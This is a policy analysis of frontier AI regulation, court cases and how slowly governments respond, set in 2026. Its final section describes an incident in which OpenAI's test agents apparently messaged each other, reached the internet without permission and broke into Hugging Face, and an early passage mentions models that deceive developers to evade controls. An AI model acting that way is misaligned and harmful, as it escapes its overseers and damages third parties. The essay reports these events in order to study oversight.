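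The definition of a critical safety incident leaves another gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, most categories in the state laws require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, but one covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not count unless the model had also deceived its developer.

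California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet, and the front page of its November complaint against OpenAI lists older laws rather than SB 53.

### New York: changes after the vote

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Of these laws, that version came closest to setting a rule for the release decision. It would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

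Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. New York governors often use the threat of a veto to change a bill that has already passed. The amended law no longer bans unreasonably risky releases, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original ones. It now follows SB 53 closely, but it gives companies less time to report incidents than SB 53 does and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise them. It contains no new whistleblower protection. New York cannot enforce the law until January 2027.

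Illinois has gone further on checking what companies say by requiring annual audits from 2028, while Connecticut concentrates on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### The fight over overriding the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In June 2025 a Senate committee tried to make certain broadband funds conditional on states accepting a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

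In December 2025, President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered "onerous". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

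The White House may have stopped a Utah AI bill through political pressure, though its legal authority to block the bill was doubtful. In February 2026 it told the state's Senate leader that HB 286, a Republican bill on safety plans and incident reports, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

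The industry's main argument for a national law is the cost of following many state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The argument is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because New York largely copied California's law.

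In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build models, possibly including the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would pre-empt state laws.

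Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan announced a rewrite that would override only weaker state laws. None of the three leading federal proposals would now override stronger state laws.

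### Who could block a model under the federal bills

All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table also includes a fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, because its shutdown power could take effect quickly.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | Test | How soon after enactment |
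|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version | Depends on setting up the regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | No release without approval | Depends on setting up the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger, judged against federal standards | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
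| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Rules due within 90 days |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a very demanding test for suspending a company's work. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary would have to find a catastrophic risk imminent. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Once such a risk is imminent, it might be too late to act. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses earlier.

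Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. The government could block a release without proving that a disaster was close, but an understaffed regulator could delay a safe and useful model.

The draft SAFE AI Act would intervene the most in company decisions. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal deployment and release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which could give a company like Hugging Face a claim.

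The draft's weakness is its delay in taking effect. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of it would not apply until December 2028. The emergency power would start much sooner, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a power for "serious and immediate danger". Until the rest applied, officials might lack the routine access needed to recognise such a danger.

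The AI Kill Switch Act could work faster. It would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it would cover only systems offered to other people and would exclude incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill in response to the Hugging Face attack, two days after OpenAI disclosed it. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

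### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will then choose which bills get hearings and votes, and will be able to subpoena documents from AI companies even if no bill passes. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI had not decided most people's votes but that strong legislation had become much more likely.

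Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and then Trump's signature. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN, and has encouraged the industry's "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted and all the Democrats supported the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, they would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

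A veto is not certain, because the administration has become more demanding. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Trump might accept a bill that put a similar requirement into law, particularly if Democrats attached it to defence legislation he wanted to sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the AP that Democrats could align their proposals with the White House's March 2026 framework on AI, but that doing so while satisfying their own voters may be difficult.

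### Where a bill can stall or shrink

Most bills never reach the president. The Great American AI Act ran to 269 pages, and up to eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. Its drafters split it into 11 bills and left the frontier safety rules for a separate one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in July the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

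Some Democrats have proposed a special committee on AI, which could reduce this problem. But Lau and colleagues write that several incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdictions. Bills will also expire if this Congress does not pass them by early January, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

Laws can be weakened after they pass. New York's governor narrowed the RAISE Act before signing it, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules before they applied. Colorado postponed its 2024 AI law and then replaced it in May 2026, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it but before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

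These stages favour whoever wants less regulation, because opponents can stop a bill at any one of them. They also give legislators a chance to correct mistakes, which matters for a technology that few of them know well. The EU would have had much weaker rules for frontier models if it had adopted its 2021 proposal quickly.

### OpenAI's blueprint

Companies lobby legislators and offer them ready-made proposals. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development. OpenAI asked Congress to base a national law on those of California, New York and Illinois, with compulsory audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. CAISI would test the most capable models before public release, and the national law would override state laws on the same risks.

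Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argued that frontier risks are national in scope, that CAISI must build up its expertise before it takes on more duties, and that companies should stay free to release models in stages. Those are reasonable grounds for introducing powers gradually, but not for permanently denying CAISI the power to block releases. A deadline protects companies from delays caused by understaffing, but Congress could let CAISI extend it if a model looked seriously dangerous.

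Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. Khan's main concern is that California's rules could disappear before the federal ones worked. Congress could override state laws immediately, but the tests, definitions and auditors meant to replace them would take years to develop. Khan gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

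The missed-deadline rule makes this worse, because the evaluation would bind companies only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up with their releases. Khan suggests the government could assess the roughly five frontier labs itself, which might be faster and more independent than creating a market of private assessors. Khan also warns that legislators who merely ratify company proposals would not satisfy the democratic principle OpenAI endorses.

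OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents would cover only "deployed models", so it might not have applied to the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face attack a month later.

### Anthropic's changing position

Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a much stronger plan, a testing system modelled on aviation in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. But on October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and would have overridden some state laws.

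In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Requiring a court order would give companies some protection against officials who block models for political reasons, a reasonable concern for a company in a dispute with the Pentagon. But a judge could also provide that protection by reviewing an order after it takes effect, with the model off the market during the case. The requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe is harder to defend, especially for a company that publicly warns about risks that are difficult to measure.

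On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined much stronger legislation. It would require risk assessments before training and internal deployment, and let the government block models that failed independent tests. Amodei also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he opposes a complete pause because he thinks it infeasible, expects great benefits from AI, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Critics in the article argue that the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

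Although Amodei's outline shows what he says he wants better than the leaked draft does, the text a company gives legislators is better evidence of what it is asking them to pass. Anthropic could settle what it is asking for by publishing a revised bill that contains the powers in Amodei's outline.

### Campaign money

People connected to AI companies also try to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political network that favours light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave another $25 million. Its backers argue that regulation entrenches the largest companies and helps China.

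Public First, which supports stricter rules and has funding from Anthropic and Amodei, says it spent more than $63 million. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's win rate is weak evidence of its influence because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

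In the clearest contest, a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost even though his side spent more, so the result doesn't prove that the money decided the race. Other state legislators may still conclude that writing an AI law will bring a well-funded opponent.

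Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in the US House with Public First's help and will now work on federal laws. He supported strict rules long before this election, but Public First's support means candidates on both sides of the argument have benefited from money linked to the companies they would regulate.

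## What courts can review, and when

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. OpenAI and Anthropic are not public bodies, so nobody can ordinarily seek judicial review of their decisions to train or release a model, however many people those decisions affect. Anyone who wants a court to examine such a decision needs another kind of claim, usually that the company injured them, broke a contract or violated a statute.

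### What judicial review tests

American courts can set aside an agency's action if it is unlawful or arbitrary. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the test in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An action is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Courts do not ask whether the agency made the best choice.

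A chief executive who approved a release without reading the safety report might fail this test badly, but no court would apply it. Constitutional rights have the same limit, so Anthropic can accuse the Pentagon of violating its freedom of speech, but a Claude user cannot bring that claim against Anthropic.

If Congress gave the Commerce Department power to license models, courts could review its approvals and refusals. Courts probably could not review the voluntary tests that the federal government now runs, because officials make no binding decision in them.

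### Other ways into court

| Claim | Who can sue | What they must show | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone who suffered injury or damage | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Damages |
| Product liability | Someone whom a product harmed | A defective design or missing warning caused the harm | Damages |
| Contract | Usually a party to the contract | The company broke its terms | Damages |
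| Charitable trust | The attorney general, and sometimes a donor | Someone misused assets given for a charitable purpose | Return of the assets, or removal of those responsible |
| Breach of a statute | Whoever the statute allows, often only a public official | The company broke a specific rule | Fines, damages or a court order |

Claimants can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. To get a permanent injunction, they must show that they have suffered an injury that money cannot repair, the balance of hardships favours them, and the order would not harm the public interest. To get a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, they must normally also show that they are likely to win.

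These claims work best for people who have already suffered harm. Federal courts require standing, meaning a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. Someone who fears that the next model will help terrorists has no such injury, and a judge would probably also find the dispute unripe, or too early to decide. Hugging Face would have a much better claim over the July attack because it knows which company's models broke in. But American negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses, so even a clear victim may recover little.

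Causation is harder to prove when a person's actions come between the model and the harm. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack, the victim would have to show that the chatbot made a difference and that its developer should have prevented the misuse. Much of the evidence would be inside the company. A court can order the company to hand it over, but only after the victim has filed a plausible case without it. Customers may also have accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration.

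European law is about to make some of these claims easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and is due to cover products sold from December 9, 2026. Injured people will not have to prove that the developer was careless. Judges can order the developer to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this too hard to prove. But the directive does not cover every kind of loss, and it compensates only individuals, so it would not help a company attacked by an AI agent.

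State officials do not have to show that they were injured themselves, so California could sue OpenAI in November without waiting for an individual victim to come forward.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court in February 2024, but dropped that case and filed a federal one on August 5. His two main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the latter because OpenAI had allegedly used charitable donations to build a business. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

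Musk asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the company's restructuring, as Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that his donations came with no promise that it would remain a non-profit, that he had wanted control of a for-profit version, and that he sued only after founding a competitor.

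Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025, because it was a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. She offered a quick trial on that claim because of the potential harm to the public, but did not expect the whole case to be ready until 2027 or 2028, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

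Without an injunction, OpenAI was free to finish restructuring. It did so in October 2025, about six months before the trial, after reaching agreements with two attorneys general. If Musk had won, the judge would have had to consider undoing a completed transaction that investors had relied on.

The trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI lasted three weeks. A nine-member jury advised Judge Gonzalez Rogers on whether OpenAI was liable, and she planned to decide any remedy herself. The clerk announced the verdict on May 18, 2026, while an expert witness was explaining how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. The jury had taken less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding.

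Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so it had to rest on something he discovered after August 2021. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives cut-off dates of August 2022 and November 2021 for the other claims. OpenAI pointed out that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

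Because the jury stopped there, the trial left the main questions open:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust;
- whether OpenAI or its leaders breached it;
- whether Altman and Brockman unjustly enriched themselves;
- whether Microsoft helped them;
- whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should have barred his claims.

The verdict therefore does not establish that OpenAI kept its charitable promises or that its restructuring was lawful. Musk wrote that the judge had given people "a free license to loot charities" if they could keep it quiet for a few years. That worry is fair when a change is hidden from donors, but OpenAI announced its for-profit arm publicly in 2019. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Time limits do protect people from claims held back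 in this way. But Musk sued too late, and no court has decided whether the public had a good case.

The order in which the court took the issues also caused delay. OpenAI and Microsoft had twice asked the judge to end the case because it was filed too late. She refused both times because the two sides disagreed about facts that a jury had to decide. It took 21 months to settle whether the suit was filed in time. The public did learn a good deal from the evidence, which included hundreds of pages of private messages and Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed models.

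Musk promised to appeal, but a losing party must usually wait for a final judgment on all claims, and his competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that on May 19 he asked for a separate judgment so that he could appeal at once. By mid-August the judge had not entered one and Musk had not filed an appeal. She had sent both sides to a mediator in July, so a settlement could still end the case without a ruling on OpenAI's mission. An appeal would be difficult because the jury decided a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn such findings.

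### Suits over harm to chatbot users

Families of teenagers who died have in some respects got further in court than Musk did. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the product had drawn him into an intense relationship with a chatbot and lacked basic protections for children. She also sued Google because of its close ties to the company.

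In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product when challenging its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. That November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

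The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, and in November it denied in court that it was responsible for his death.

Both companies changed their products before any court had found them liable, so a lawsuit can evidently influence a company long before trial. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the lawsuits, because regulators, senators and California's legislature were pressing the same companies at the time. Because of the Character.AI settlement, no jury decided whether the design was defective, so other developers learned little about what the law requires.

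These cases suit the courts because each has an identifiable victim and a record of what the chatbot wrote. The threat of damages would do less to deter a catastrophe than the size of the harm suggests, because a company that caused $1 trillion of damage could not pay for it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Courts have much more authority when a government acts against a company. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

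After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March. Because Congress assigned challenges under the two statutes to different courts, Anthropic filed two suits on March 9.

In California, Lin suspended the measures on March 26, 17 days later. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. To justify its three actions, the government had produced a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of them had happened. The memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished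 Anthropic for its speech, had not given it a hearing first, and had misapplied the statute.

In April, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute, citing an active military conflict. It upheld that designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training Claude to refuse certain tasks gave the Pentagon reason to worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

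The rulings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they apply different statutes. The statute before Lin covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training as manipulation, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not American companies that openly build in safety limits.

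The two courts disagree about free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Katsas's explanation is plausible for the Pentagon's own systems, since a military that depends on a model needs to know what the model will do. But it doesn't explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, or why contractors could not use it for work unrelated to the military, and Lin's account fits those measures better.

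In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude while preventing it from imposing much wider penalties on a supplier that disagreed.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued, among other things, that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors'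 defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the broader ban.

### How courts could limit future AI rules

Companies can also go to court to challenge regulations meant to protect the public, and since 2024 they have had a better chance of winning such cases against federal agencies. For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

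This matters for AI because legislators cannot foresee every new capability and tend to use broad terms. Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department block models that posed a "catastrophic risk", and the department interpreted that to include models able to automate AI research. Under Chevron, a court would have upheld any reasonable reading. Now the department would have to convince a judge that its reading was the best, which could take months or years.

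Congress can reduce the problem by expressly letting the department define a term within stated limits. *Loper Bright* also did not change the deference judges give to an agency's factual findings, such as whether a model can hack into a bank. Independent interpretation does not always favour companies either. The D.C. Circuit interpreted "manipulate" independently and still ruled for the Pentagon.

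Other recent decisions add to the risk. The Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury trial before the SEC can fine them, so an AI regulator might have to go to court to impose similar penalties.

Companies can also challenge state laws on free-speech grounds. California requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data, and xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. A district court refused to suspend the law. xAI appealed, and California replied that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

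Rules that require a company to express an opinion are more vulnerable than those that require facts. In 2024 the same appeals court continued to block a California rule requiring online businesses to report how their services might harm children and how they would reduce the danger. SB 53's risk assessments look somewhat similar. California could answer that they concern physical dangers rather than lawful content. That is a good distinction, but the courts have not settled the question. A company ordered to withhold a model might also argue that the model's output is speech. The Florida judge in Garcia's case was not ready to accept that argument, but other judges might accept it.

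### How long courts take, and why

In the mid-2020s, the median time from filing a federal civil case to trial was roughly three years, according to the judiciary's statistics. Very few cases get that far, because most settle or are dismissed. The AI cases have moved faster, partly because judges sped up some of them. The table's entry for the competition case over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone comes from Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

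| Case | Filed | Early ruling | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | August 2024 | Injunction refused, March 2025 | Main claims too late, May 2026 | 21 months |
| Garcia v. Character.AI | October 2024 | Most claims allowed, May 2025 | Agreement to settle, January 2026 | About 15 months |
| Musk's companies v. OpenAI (competition) | August 2025 | Dismissal refused, autumn 2025 | Trial set for March 2027 | Nearly 19 months to trial |
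| Anthropic v. Pentagon (California) | March 2026 | Injunction granted after 17 days | Ruling for Anthropic, August 2026 | 5½ months |
| Anthropic v. Pentagon (Washington) | March 2026 | Suspension refused after 30 days | Ruling for the Pentagon, September 2026 | 6½ months |

The Pentagon cases were quicker partly because judges could decide them largely on documents, without a jury. Appeals would add to all of these times.

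Some of the delay is worth having, because courts let each side see and answer the other's evidence, and judges must normally explain their decisions in writing. A higher court can check each step of the reasoning in Lin's 59-page order. By contrast, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and Trump announced the company's punishment on social media. If a regulator could ban a model that quickly, with no court to check its reasons, it could use the same power against a developer that had criticised the president.

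That is a strong argument for taking time over a final judgment, but a weaker one for letting the disputed conduct continue in the meantime. Courts can issue temporary orders within weeks, as Lin did. But the person asking for the order normally has to show that they are likely to win, so when the evidence is evenly balanced, the company can go ahead. Musk's failed request left OpenAI free to restructure, which a court could at least try to reverse, whereas no court could reverse the publication of a model's weights.

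## Why public measures arrive late

The response time of a public measure runs from a company's decision, or from an incident, until somebody has carried out a binding measure in reply. It is the sum of four delays:

- finding out, which ends when a public body learns what happened;
- deciding to act, which includes gathering enough evidence to choose a measure;
- making the measure binding, by passing a law, completing a regulator's procedure or winning in court;
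- carrying it out, which includes any grace period.

The table gives a dated example for each mechanism. A company's own stop is a useful benchmark, although it is not a public measure. The last two rows show how fast OpenAI's models were changing.

| Mechanism | Example | Time | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own stop | OpenAI's training run of September 20, 2026, from alert to halt | About 2½ hours | Deciding |
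| Temporary court order | Anthropic v. Pentagon, March 9–26, 2026 | 17 days | Making it binding |
| State attorney general | California v. OpenAI, from disclosure on July 21 to lawsuit on November 16, 2026 | Nearly 4 months, no order yet | Deciding |
| EU AI Office | Hugging Face attack, from disclosure on July 21 to December 4, 2026 | 4½ months, no restriction or fine yet | Deciding |
| Act of Congress | AI Kill Switch Act, introduced July 23, 2026 | Over 4 months, still a bill | Making it binding |
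| Shareholder proposal | Alphabet, from the December 2026 deadline to the June 2027 vote | About 6 months | Making it binding (votes are normally advisory) |
| Trial | Musk v. OpenAI, August 2024 to May 2026 | 21 months | Making it binding |
| State law | California, February 2024 to January 2026 | 23 months | Making it binding |
| EU fine | Google, March 2024 to July 2026 | 28 months | Making it binding |
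| EU law | AI Act, April 2021 to August 2026 | 63 months | Making it binding (37 months) |
| *Release interval* | Astra, unreleased on August 26, to Astra 6.1, planned for October 2026 | Under 10 weeks | |
| *Capability growth* | Sol, the flagship in July, was below OpenAI's Critical level; OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached it | One model generation | |

OpenAI was still delaying Astra on August 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It later cancelled Astra 6.1, so the interval shows only the pace it had planned. The Critical level is also a crude measure of growth, because it marks one threshold in one skill.

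Finding out is not the longest delay in any row, but only because most of these examples start when the problem was already public.

Dividing a response time by a release interval gives a striking but misleading number. A company that released a model every ten weeks would have released about 27 while the EU was preparing to enforce the AI Act. That does not make the law 27 models too late for the next one, because the EU has to pass it only once. The AI Office sent its first formal requests within four weeks of gaining its powers. (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on August 26, three days before the date in some other accounts.)

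The ratio also depends on the starting date. Musk's case took 21 months, but he first sued about five years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm. And a low ratio can be falsely reassuring, since OpenAI's agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face in three days.

### How OpenAI lost control of its agents

The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, followed weeks of warning signs inside OpenAI. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported the warning by two employees.

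| Date in 2026 | What people knew or decided |
|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees warn top executives about weak security. The executives answer that testing must move quickly so that the models can come out on time. |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | On-call staff investigate an alert and decide that the test need not stop. |
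| July 5 | The security team opens an incident and makes repairs, unaware of what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI restarts the tests within days. |
| July 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19–20 | After a new alert, OpenAI begins stopping the tests and works out that its own agents were responsible. |
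| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public. |

Somebody had to act by July 10 to prevent the attack. After the first signs, OpenAI's staff had about six weeks and three clear occasions to stop the tests. OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Those signals are easier to recognize in hindsight, but the employees' warning was clear at the time. No public body is known to have been told about the problem during those six weeks, so none appears to have had a chance to act.

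Public bodies began to respond soon after the disclosure. Two members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch bill on July 23. By July 31 the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena, and other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents. California served its own subpoena in September and sued in November.

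In October the Commission revealed that it had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By December 4, no regulator or court had announced a binding restriction on OpenAI over the attack.

Stan reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a corporate blog post. The Commission seems to have known earlier, since its officials say OpenAI told them before it told the public, but it still depended on the company to come forward. In September, Benifei urged the AI Office to get access to models and evaluate them itself "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting", according to Euronews (2026).

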